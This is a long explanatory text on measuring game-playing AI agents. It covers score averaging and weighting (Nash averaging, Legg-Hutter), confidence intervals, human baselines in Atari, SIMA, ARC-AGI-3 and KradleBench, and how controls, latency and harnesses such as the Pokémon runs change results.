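Errors in measuring the specialist also tend to inflate the average. If a specialist's true success rate is 20% and the general agent's is 30%, the correct ratio is 1.5. Measuring the specialist at 15% gives a ratio of 2.0 and measuring it at 25% gives 1.2, which average 1.6. Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA three times but each specialist only once, so this bias could have affected their result.

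The evidence that SIMA did better is still strong. A permutation test for each environment repeatedly shuffled the labels on the two agents' results to measure how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. The highest of the seven probabilities was 3.6%. It is therefore safer to conclude that training on many games helped in every environment than that it helped by 67%.

XLand, a DeepMind environment that generates its own games, has an enormous number of tasks, and the same total reward can reflect poor play in one and excellent play in another. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) defines the reward as one point for every time step in which the player's goal holds. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere, a player that starts beside it can earn almost all the points by standing still. If the sphere starts out of sight, even a perfect player misses points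 while searching.

The XLand researchers normalised scores against reference scores and reported percentiles instead of a single mean. An agent's 10th percentile is the score it exceeds on 90% of tasks, so a high value means it rarely fails badly. An agent can't raise its 10th percentile by excelling at one game. But a percentile doesn't show which tasks the agent fails, and the researchers revised their normalisation during training. If the reference scores rise, an agent's normalised score falls even though it plays as before.

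### Choosing the weights

A weighted average of game scores is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the score on game i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A plain mean gives every game a weight of 1/n, which is also a choice of weights.

Suppose Game 1 in the example above has weight w and the other four games share the rest equally. Without a cap on scores, A's average is 10w + 0.3(1 − w) and B's is 1.1w + 0.675(1 − w), so A wins whenever w is more than about 0.04. With scores capped at 1, B wins whenever w is less than 1.

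Testers also choose weights when they decide whether to average over tasks or over games. An agent that passes 80% of 900 tasks in one game and 20% of 100 tasks in another passes 74% of all tasks, but its average over the two games is 50%. Adding tasks to one game changes the 74% figure even if the agent's pass rate in each game stays the same.

Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence tries to cover every possible environment:

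Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that nobody can compute this sum and that it may give too much weight to the simplest tasks. A large commercial game, which takes up billions of bits, would presumably get almost no weight. The formula is valuable as a definition, but it shows that even a sum over all environments needs a rule for how much each one counts.

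Ying and colleagues prefer to weight games by how likely people are to create and share them, but their sample covers a much narrower range. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5, then used a model to select those that could be played in a few minutes and rewritten for a web browser. Long strategy games and large 3-D worlds therefore get no weight, and action and casual games were the most common types in the final hundred.

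Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to handle redundant tasks. Suppose agent P always passes a jumping task and fails a memory task, while agent Q does the opposite. Each averages 50%. If the tester adds two more copies of the jumping task, P's average rises to 75% and Q's falls to 25%, even though the copies add no new information about either agent.

Nash averaging treats the evaluation as a contest in which one player chooses a mix of agents to get the highest score and an opponent chooses a mix of tasks to make that score as low as possible. They reach an equilibrium when neither can do better by changing their mix. With one jumping task and one memory task, the opponent gives each a weight of 1/2. With three copies of the jumping task, each copy gets 1/6 and the memory task still gets 1/2, so P and Q still score 50% each.

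Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including human players, on 54 Atari games. The human players tied for first place, although several agents beat them on the ordinary average. The researchers concluded that the suite contained too many games that suited the agents and too few that tested specifically human skills.

This is a reason to doubt the ordinary average, but the tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. All agents with weight in the equilibrium must get the same score, because the player choosing agents would otherwise drop the weaker ones. The tie therefore shows only that human play belonged in the best mix against the hardest games. The results also predate Agent57, which passed the human baseline on all the games.

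*Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains why researchers still want this property. If copies of a task do no harm, a tester can include every available task without first removing those that overlap. This is especially useful for language models, which people test with many similar prompts. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when data on many more exist. Nash averaging also gives a tester no way to make an important task count more. Someone choosing an agent to guide a robot through a warehouse would want navigation to count heavily, even if the opponent found many harder tasks.

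### How much of a difference is luck?

Scores change from run to run because a learning agent starts from random settings and explores at random, a language model may choose different words, and the game may place enemies in different positions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result from a single training run as an anecdote.

If a researcher trains the same agent five times and gets normalised scores of 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.74, the mean is 0.56. The standard deviation s, which measures the spread, is 0.123. The standard error of the mean is s/√n = 0.123/√5 = 0.055. For five runs, Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, so the 95% confidence interval is

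0.56 ± 2.78 × 0.055, or about 0.41 to 0.71.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which is too narrow because five runs are too few to estimate the spread accurately. Another agent with a mean of 0.50 could easily be just as good.

A confidence interval based on the t-distribution assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it doesn't need that assumption, though it usually needs more runs. For a benchmark with several games, Agarwal and colleagues draw runs at random from each game's results, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original data. They calculate the average, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. They found that this worked well with ten runs per game, but the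 intervals were too narrow with three.

Agarwal and colleagues ran five learning methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, where earlier papers had mostly used three to five runs. They found that one method, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although OTR had the higher published scores. Some groups had also reported an agent's best score during training instead of its final score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER that way, it did far better than CURL, a method that had appeared to beat it.

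Nobody retrains a model like GPT-5 for a game benchmark, but its play still varies between matches. In *Orak*, GPT-5 scored 25 in StarCraft II with a standard deviation of 50, which corresponds to one win in four matches. GPT-4o scored 100, winning all four. The difference could be due to chance. If two equally good models played four matches each and won five in total, the wins would split four to one in 1 case out of 7.

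Success rates from small samples have very wide confidence intervals. An agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 episodes has a 95% Wilson interval of about 40% to 89%. The true rate can be uncertain even when every attempt ends the same way, since an agent with a true success rate of 45% would fail five attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

A large benchmark gives steadier averages. Ouyang and colleagues ran all 170 GameWorld tasks ten times with each of four set-ups, which paired a Qwen model with one of two interfaces. Each set-up's overall score had a standard deviation of between 0.5 and 1.4 points across the runs. In the main results, Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by 41.9% to 40.6% in average progress. If each score has a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between them has one of about 1.4 points, so a lead of 1.3 points could easily be luck. Ouyang and colleagues warn against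 reading much into such small gaps.

Comparing many agents makes differences due to chance more likely. GameWorld's 18 combinations of model and interface form 153 pairs. If all 18 were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would show a significant difference in about eight pairs. One solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Ying and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among their top six models.

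Repeating the same tasks also can't show how an agent would do on other games. A tester can estimate that by resampling the games themselves. If five games are drawn with replacement from the five in the A and B example, the chance of leaving out Game 1 is (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. B has the higher mean in those samples, even though the mean is the one measure that favours A in the original example. A has the higher mean in all the other samples.

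### What to report beside the average

The most useful addition is a table that lists, for each game, the agent's raw score, the scores for random play and people, and the number of episodes. Such a table clearly shows A's near-total failure in three games. For a large suite, a chart can serve the same purpose. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, publish a grid of every agent's average progress in each of the 34 games.

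Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows what share of runs scored above each possible threshold. In the example, A exceeds 0.5 on 40% of games and B on 80%, but A exceeds 2 on 20% and B on none. The curves cross, so neither agent is better at every threshold. The curves for two real Atari agents, IQN and Rainbow, also cross, with IQN doing better above a normalised score of about 2 and worse below it.

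Researchers should give a confidence interval with each average and state whether it reflects variation across training runs, episodes or choices of games, because the interval's width can differ greatly between these. They should also state whether a score is an agent's average or its best attempt. They should choose the weights and the main summary before they see the results, because when several averages are available, they can often find one that ranks their own agent first.

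Researchers can publish the score of every run, so that a reader who needs an agent for navigation can leave out the combat games and calculate a different average. Agarwal and colleagues did this and also released free software for the calculations.

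## What does "human level" mean in a game?

An agent with a human-normalised score of 1 has matched the human players used as the baseline. A claim of "human level" therefore depends on who those players were, how much they had practised and what limits they played under. The same agent can be far above human level on one baseline and far below it on another.

### The games tester and the world record

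The usual human baseline for most Atari games comes from a professional games tester. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) used the tester's scores in their DQN paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. The researchers counted DQN as human-level on a game if it reached 75% of the tester's score.

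Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) later built Agent57, the first agent to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. But Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) had already argued, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, that beating this baseline did not make an agent superhuman. They compared agents with human world records instead, and the difference can be enormous:

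| | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 32 | 4,753 |
| Agent | 401 (DQN) | 9,352 (Agent57) |
| World record | 864 | 1,219,200 |

DQN's human-normalised score in Breakout is about 13 when the human reference is a games tester, but 0.46 when it is the world record. In Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored almost twice as much as the tester but less than 1% of the record.

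Part of that gap comes from time limits. Atari tests often stop an episode after five or thirty minutes, while a record attempt can last hours. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let an episode continue for as long as the agent kept scoring.

World records have their own problems as a baseline. A record is somebody's best result, while researchers usually report an agent's average. If a player's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of 1,000 attempts will be about 165, even if the player's skill never changes. Record holders also tend to specialise, and no one person holds the record on all 57 games, so an agent could fall short of every record and still play more games well than any record holder.

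The tester's scores are a reasonable guide to what a competent player can do after a short introduction, but not to how well people can play a game. Toromanoff and colleagues were right to object when researchers used the scores to claim superhuman play.

### Experienced players fail too

Abi Raad and colleagues used a more demanding comparison for the first SIMA agent: people who already knew the game. These players succeeded in 60% of the No Man's Sky episodes and the agent in 34%, on tasks as complex as "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The agent's score was therefore about a third of the maximum but more than half of the experienced players' score.

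Because the judging was strict, players failed some tasks through harmless habits, such as entering analysis mode after scanning when told to "mine oxygen". The players had also helped collect SIMA's training data. An agent that imitated such players perfectly would presumably pick up some of the same habits, and might not score much above 60% either. It would then be at "human level" on this test while failing about two tasks in five.

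The comparison covered only one game, so it doesn't show how close SIMA was to human players in Valheim or in the research environments, where the tasks and checks were different.

### Three seconds to finish a task

The SIMA 2 team collected human results on its full test suite. In the games the agent had trained on, the players again had experience from the data collection, and they had the same time limits as the agent. *SIMA 2* reports that some of these limits were as short as three seconds, and that people often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention when the task began, had connection delays, or couldn't work the controls as fluidly as the agent.

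A short time limit can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in success rate. Suppose ten players open a menu in 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.5 seconds. They succeed 30% of the time with a three-second limit and 90% of the time with a four-second limit. An agent that always takes 2.9 seconds scores 100% under both limits, so the extra second cuts its lead over the players from 70 percentage points to 10.

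The researchers therefore also measured human performance without the limits and treat that result as a rough upper bound. The gap between SIMA 2 and the experienced players widens when the players can take as long as they need.

Whether the comparison should include a time limit depends on the task. In a fight, speed is part of the skill, so a time limit makes sense. But if the task is to compare the prices of two items in a menu, few people would care whether it takes three seconds or five. Connection delays are a fault of the test in both cases, so it would be unfair to count them against the players.

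In tasks with several steps, people also had the advantage of seeing all the instructions at the start, while the agent received each one only after completing the previous one. A player who knows the next job is to collect stone can look out for it while collecting wood.

### Why beginners don't stay beginners

For its two held-out games, the team recruited people who had played video games before, but never these two, so that they would be as new to the games as the agent was. The team explained the basic mechanics and controls in writing, gave no help with particular tasks, and measured the participants' first attempts. These beginners succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and about 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

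Both figures are imprecise. They are consistent with one attempt per task, with 3 successes out of 16 in MineDojo and 8 out of 25 in ASKA. If so, the 95% Wilson intervals would run from about 7% to 43% for MineDojo and from about 17% to 52% for ASKA.

Collecting more data is hard because people learn so fast. Within two or three tasks, a player picks up the game's mechanics and the layout of its world, and is no longer a beginner. Someone who spends most of the first task looking for the crafting menu can open it at once in the second, and someone who passes a pile of stones while searching for berries knows where to go when the next task calls for stone.

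The agent's neural network doesn't change during the test, so the agent starts the last task with the same knowledge it had at the start of the first. SIMA 2's full MineDojo test had 750 episodes, so a human baseline would need 375 people if each person can provide only two attempts as a beginner.

If the same few people had kept playing, their success rate would have risen, and "human level" would have depended on when the researchers stopped counting. *SIMA 2* uses two human standards for ASKA. One is the beginners' 32%. The other comes from recordings of people with at least several hours of experience, which the team used as a reference when the agent practised the game.

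The SIMA 2 team suggests that the agent's performance on its first attempts is approaching that of a person new to the game, but cautions against relying too much on a direct comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored badly. With another minute, a person walking towards the right tree would probably reach it, while an agent searching the wrong part of the forest might still not find it. People and agents could therefore have the same success rate under one time limit and very different rates under another.

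Beginners also bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game. A person who has played other survival games expects to need wood, and SIMA 2 could draw on Gemini's knowledge of Minecraft. There is no obvious way to check whether the human beginners and SIMA 2 started with equal knowledge.

### A test built around first attempts

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to reduce the role of such knowledge. It consists of 2-D, turn-based games with no stated rules or goals. The player has to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning by taking actions and seeing what changes. The games avoid language and facts about the outside world. Each has several levels, which generally get harder.

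ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the human baseline uses only each person's first run of a game, for comparison with the AI's first run, because the test should measure learning and not memory. During the preview, people could play anonymously before logging in, so a run recorded as someone's first might have been their third. ARC Prize decided not to use those runs for scoring and planned a controlled study with more than 200 participants.

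Its metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)².

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent finishes in 25, its score is (20/25)² = 0.64. It would get 0.25 for finishing in 40 actions, 0.01 for finishing in 200, and 0 for not finishing. Finishing in 18 actions would give 1.23, but the maximum is 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut doesn't affect the result too much.

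The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of a five-level game with scores of 1.15, 1, 0.64 and 0.25. Its game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.40.

It could score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, without finishing the fifth level, however efficiently it played the other four. The total score is the plain average over all games.

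Squaring the ratio penalises brute force heavily. In robot navigation, a common measure, success weighted by path length, gives half credit to a robot that takes a route twice as long as necessary. RHAE gives only quarter credit to an agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline. An agent that completes all five levels this way scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. The scores are close, even though only the first agent worked out the whole game.

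Low scores are therefore easy to misread. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. An agent that solved every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would score exactly 1%. A score below 1% shows that an agent was far less efficient than people, but readers need a separate count of completed levels to know how much it could solve.

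### Which beginner sets the standard?

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize later replaced this with the median player on each level and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15.

The score depends heavily on which player the agent is compared with. Suppose ten people complete a level in 12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 30 and 50 actions. The old rule compared the agent with the second-best player, who took 15. The current rule uses the median player. When the number of players is even, it takes the slower of the middle two, who took 22 here. An agent that needs 30 actions would have scored (15/30)² = 25% under the old rule and scores (22/30)² = 54% under the current one. The median player would have scored only 46% under the old rule, so an agent could have matched a typical person and still appeared well below human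 level.

The new baseline is still stricter than it sounds because it includes only people who complete the level. If four people complete it, the third-best of them sets the baseline, no matter how many others get stuck.

Many people got stuck on some games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many levels each of ten people completed in the public games. In wa30, five completed all nine levels, and the other five completed between five and eight. In vc33, six completed all seven levels and one completed none. If those ten people set the baseline for the last level of wa30, the baseline is the third-best result among the five who finished, and the other seven people did worse or didn't complete the level.

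ARC Prize found in its tests that humans as a group can solve every game in the benchmark, but a typical person would fail to finish some of them and would score below 100% overall. An agent that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical first-time player.

Agents have now reached that level. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, although its total score depended heavily on the harness. The easier baseline can't account for most of the improvement since March. It roughly doubled the score in the example above, while the best published scores rose from below 1% at launch to above 60% with Astra.

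### What an action count leaves out

RHAE counts an action only if it affects the state of the game, so reasoning steps and calls to outside tools are not counted. An agent can spend an hour thinking between two moves, or write a program that simulates the game and use it to search for the shortest solution, and its score will depend only on the moves it makes in the game.

A good argument for counting actions is that each action in an unfamiliar game is also an experiment, so the total measures how much evidence a player needed to understand the rules. Astra turned the games it played into compact sets of logical rules, and ARC Prize describes a shorthand the model developed to keep track of them. An agent that can work out such rules after a few moves has learned efficiently from its experience, whatever it did between moves.

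An agent with a high score may still have used a great deal of computing. Astra's runs cost between $19,000 and $26,000, depending on the harness, but the score doesn't take cost into account. Two agents with equal scores can differ a thousandfold in cost or speed. Using few actions may matter most to someone choosing an agent to explore a building, where every wrong turn takes time and battery power. But an agent that thinks for ten minutes is useless to someone who needs an answer in two seconds.

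Counting actions can also understate what people can do. A person may try a few keys out of curiosity, because that is easier than thinking about what they might do. If the game penalized each action, the same person might think first. The baseline therefore reflects how people chose to play as well as how quickly they understood the game.

In SIMA 2's tests, the clock kept running and people lost points for reacting slowly, but ARC-AGI-3's games don't advance until the player acts, so a slow agent loses no points. Speed alone could put an agent above human level on one kind of test and far below it on the other.

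### A baseline of one person

KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark that Kradle published in November 2026, compares agents with one expert player. The expert came second overall but was clearly first in combat.

The combat result is the more informative of the two, because one person is enough to show that a human can fight better in Minecraft than any of the agents tested. The result is unlikely to be a peculiarity of this player, since SIMA 2 is also weak in combat and agents in GTAGym had trouble with chasing and escaping.

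The expert's second place overall is much harder to interpret, because another expert might have beaten the agent that came first. Suppose experts' scores on such a benchmark follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that scores 78 is better than about 79% of experts. If the tester picks one expert at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that the expert will win and the headline result will be reversed.

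Having the same expert play more episodes gives a better estimate of that person's ability, but no information about how much experts differ. With ten experts whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average would be 10/√10, or about 3 points, and the tester could also report how many of the ten the agent beat. That would be more useful than a single "human" line on a chart, especially if some of the experts were much better at building than at fighting.

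Expert players are expensive to recruit, and a small team may only be able to afford one. The Atari baseline also relies heavily on one professional tester, yet researchers used it for years to judge whether agents were better than "humans". A benchmark with one human player should describe its result as a comparison with that player and report the player's experience with the game.

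## How much of a score comes from the controls, the clock and the software around the model?

The people in a human baseline usually play the same game in real time with the same controls, but agents on one leaderboard may not. One agent may use a keyboard and mouse while the game runs, while another picks from a short list of commands in a game that pauses between its moves, helped by software that draws a map as it goes. The difference between their scores may then have little to do with their models.

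### One guard, three sets of controls

Suppose an agent in a first-person shooter has to hit a guard who stands 30 degrees to its left.

If the agent gets the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse, it has to find the guard in the picture, estimate the angle and move the mouse the right distance. If the game turns the view by 0.1 degrees for each unit of mouse movement, a 30-degree turn takes 300 units. If the guard fills 4 degrees of the view, the agent can be off by up to 20 units either way. An agent that recognises the guard but moves the mouse only 250 units will hit the wall beside him.

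With named commands, the agent might choose "look left" three times, turning 10 degrees each time, and then "fire". It still has to see the guard, but it no longer needs fine control. Commands can also make a task harder. If the guard stood at 35 degrees, the agent would miss whether it turned 30 degrees or 40.

With access to game data, the agent might learn that it is at position (2, 3), looking along the x-axis, and that the guard is at (9, 7). The angle to the guard is then arctan(4/7), or about 30 degrees, and one line of code can turn the view by that amount and fire, so the agent doesn't need to see anything. The data may also include guards behind walls, which no human player could know about.

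All three agents could pass the task, but only the one with the mouse would have shown that it can aim from a picture.

Ouyang and colleagues ran five models in GameWorld with both keyboard-and-mouse controls and named commands. The scores are average progress towards the tasks' targets:

| Model | Keyboard and mouse | Named commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% |
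| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% |

In GameWorld, named commands raised the models' scores by an average of 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between full reruns of the benchmark. But each command stands for a single fixed input, such as a key press, and the software rejects anything bigger, such as "craft a workbench". The commands only save the model from remembering which key does what. A command like "walk to the kitchen" would find the route for the model, and would probably change the scores much more.

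With named commands, GLM-4.6V gave an invalid answer 8.3% of the time, usually because its reply contained no command the software could carry out. Qwen3-VL-30B gave invalid answers 2.7% of the time with named commands and less than 0.1% with keyboard and mouse. A weak score can therefore be partly due to the form of a model's answers rather than its play.

### Why Gemini scored 3% on SIMA's tasks

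The keyboard and mouse were a far bigger obstacle in the SIMA 2 team's tests. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically checked tasks. SIMA 2, a Flash-Lite model trained on gameplay, did far better.

A success rate depends on both understanding the instruction and getting every action that follows right, so the untrained models may have understood more than the 3% or 7% of instructions they completed. Suppose a model understands 90% of its tasks, each task takes ten correct actions, and the model gets each action right 75% of the time. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 5%. A model that understood every task, with the same accuracy per action, would score only 5.6%.

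An earlier SIMA result also suggests that control matters a great deal. The version of SIMA that had learned to play but received no instructions still passed 11% of its No Man's Sky tasks. It seems to have done at least as well as the models that were told what to do but couldn't play well, although the tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The Gemini results show that general models of 2025 could not play these games with a keyboard and mouse, however much they knew about them. This matters to anyone who wants to use such a model as a player straight away. The results don't show how the same models would have done with named commands, or in a game that paused for them.

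### When the game doesn't wait

In a game that keeps running while the agent decides, every action comes late. The software has to capture the picture and send it to the model, the model has to compute an answer, and the software has to carry it out. This delay is the agent's latency. Lumine 2 takes 136 milliseconds per step, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels less than 3 metres. In Ouyang and colleagues' real-time tests, Qwen3-VL-235B took 6.2 seconds per step with keyboard and mouse, long enough for the same car to travel 124 metres.

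Many testers freeze the game while the model computes, so that a slow model plays the same game as a fast one. GameWorld does this by default, running the game for only about 200 to 500 milliseconds for each action.

Pausing also gives the agent extra time to think, which no human player has. In Temple Run 2, where the player has to jump and turn at speed, an agent can take unlimited time to analyze each half-second of play. Its score measures how well it chooses moves without time pressure, so a good score is weak evidence that it could play the game as people do. A paused test also can't measure how well an agent decides when to stop thinking and act.

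Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original VideoGameBench tests, completed 0.48% of the real-time version and 1.6% of VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses while the model responds. The score tripled, but the model still completed so little of the Lite version that slow reactions can't have been its main problem. The checkpoints are also so far apart that a single extra one could explain much of the gain.

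GameWorld's results look stranger, because the models seem to do better when the game doesn't wait:

| Model and controls | Progress, paused | Progress, real time | Seconds per step, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, keyboard and mouse | 31.4% | 33.2% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, keyboard and mouse | 30.8% | 33.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named commands | 30.8% | 34.0% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, named commands | 30.6% | 32.9% | 3.4 |

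Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the paused and real-time conditions directly. Each agent gets 100 actions in both, but in real time the game also runs while the model computes its next action. At 6.2 seconds per step, 100 actions last more than ten minutes, whereas the paused game runs for only 20 to 50 seconds. A longer game leaves more time for a score to build up. It may also include more attempts, since GameWorld restarts a game after a failure and keeps the best progress.

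The real-time test probably understates the value of speed, because it limits models to 100 actions and so gives slower ones more game time. With keyboard and mouse, the larger Qwen model takes about 10 actions per minute and the smaller one 25, so the larger model got a much longer game. Their published real-time scores are nearly level, with the larger model ahead by 0.2 points with keyboard and mouse and 1.1 with named commands. It would be fairer to give both models the same amount of game time.

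Real-time scores also depend on the computer that runs the model and, if the model runs on a company's servers, on how busy they are. The same model could score higher next month because its owner bought faster chips. The higher score would be useful to someone who plans to use the model, but it would not be evidence that the model makes better decisions.

### The argument over AlphaStar's speed

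Latency usually holds language models back, but in 2019 researchers and players were arguing about whether speed gave an agent an unfair advantage. That January, DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the war game StarCraft II, winning all ten matches. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

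Critics replied that the average hid how fast AlphaStar acted at the moments that decided the matches. In fights, it exceeded 1,000 actions per minute, and its actions were precise, while a human player's count includes many repeated clicks that do nothing. An agent could perform 250 actions in a ten-second battle, a rate of 1,500 per minute, and only 30 in the next fifty seconds, and still average 280. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, whereas people have to move the camera. MaNa, one of the professionals, then won a live match against a new version that had to control a camera.

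The critics were right that an average can't show whether a contest was fair. DeepMind accepted much of this in practice, restricting the later version of AlphaStar to a camera view and 22 actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that this version still ranked above 99.8% of active players. Speed had therefore helped the first AlphaStar, but it can't have been the only reason the agent was strong.

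A short-window limit like this would also suit today's benchmarks. Once fast agents such as Lumine 2 play against people, testers will need to know how quickly the agents react and how many actions they can take in a short burst.

### What the software around a model supplies

Each call to a language model starts from the text and images in its prompt, so the model has no record of its last move unless the harness includes one. The model can process only a limited amount at once, a limit called its context window.

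An agent with no memory that is looking for the way out of a large cave may walk into the same dead end again and again. A harness can put recent moves into the prompt, which helps until the oldest ones no longer fit. It can let the model write notes, such as "the north tunnel is blocked", and show them to the model again later. It can draw a map of every square the agent has visited, so the agent doesn't have to remember the cave's shape. With a code tool, the model can write a program that finds the shortest path across that map. The harness may also reload a saved game when the agent fails.

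Some of these aids take over more of the task than others. A model that keeps notes still has to decide what is worth remembering, but one with an automatic map and a ready-made route finder only has to choose a destination, so the task tests navigation much less. Retries can raise an agent's score a lot without making the agent any better. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once in three.

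More memory doesn't always help. Ouyang and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds of play Qwen3-VL-235B could see. With named commands, its progress rose from 30.0% with no earlier rounds to 30.6% with two. With keyboard and mouse, it fell from 30.3% to 28.7%, while the prompt tripled in length and each step took 12.8 seconds instead of 7.2. They suggest that the model can see from past commands what it was trying to do, while past key presses mostly distract it. That is plausible, although differences this small could be partly luck.

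*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on six well-known games, using a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that testers can switch on and off. If a model does badly at a puzzle from the picture but well with the perception module on, it probably had trouble reading the board rather than solving the puzzle.

Testers need to try the modules in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of puzzles without help, 30% with the perception module, 10% with the memory module and 60% with both. Memory adds 30 points when the perception module lets the model read the board but nothing otherwise, so no single number describes its contribution for this model. Running all eight combinations of three modules is expensive, but in this example, testing one module at a time would have revealed only 20 of the 50 points that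 perception and memory add together.

### Pokémon runs with very different help

The best-known public examples of harnesses are the live-streamed attempts to finish Pokémon games, in which the player explores a large world, collects creatures and wins eight badges before a final series of battles. The streams made it tempting to rank the models by how far they got. But each model had different help:

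| Model | Game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Red | Screenshots, some game data, a file of notes, and a tool for walking to a chosen point on the screen | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Blue | Screenshots, game data, a map of explored areas, and specialised helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | Finished |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Red | Screenshots, game data, a map and notes | Finished |
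| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | FireRed | Screenshots only, with no game data | Finished |

Claude spent days lost in a cave, the kind of place where a map of explored areas is most useful. Gemini had such a map. Claude might not have got stuck with the same help, so Gemini's success doesn't show that it was the better player.

Even two runs by the same model can be hard to compare. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives 813 hours for the first completed game and about 406 for the second. Joel Zhang, who developed the harness, kept changing it during the first run but left it fixed in the second, so at least part of the speedup may have come from his improvements.

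The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model beat FireRed, a remake of Red, with a "vision-only harness". The model had to read the screen itself, so it had less help with perception than the 2025 harnesses gave.

A model can also build most of its own harness. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes software in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. The agent began Pokémon Red and Emerald without hand-made tools and reached goals in the early and middle parts of the games. Those goals fall short of finishing, but the agent had to create for itself the kind of aids that a developer had built for Gemini.

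### Three scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar 2-D games, gives the clearest measurement of how much a harness affects scores, because several groups have run the same model on the same games.

The benchmark has three sets of games, and their scores aren't interchangeable. Anyone can download and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests leading models on a semi-private set, which it sends only to companies that agree not to keep the data, and reserves a private set for the final ranking of its competition. It describes the public games as harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set in the same harness.

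Those scores puzzled OpenAI because its model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers read through the model's attempts and found two problems in the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture in ARC-AGI-3 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells (4,096 in all). At one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 pictures, so an agent on its fiftieth move could no longer see how the game had begun.

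In July 2026, OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and the software summarised the history when it grew too long, a method called compaction, instead of deleting the oldest part. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same set.

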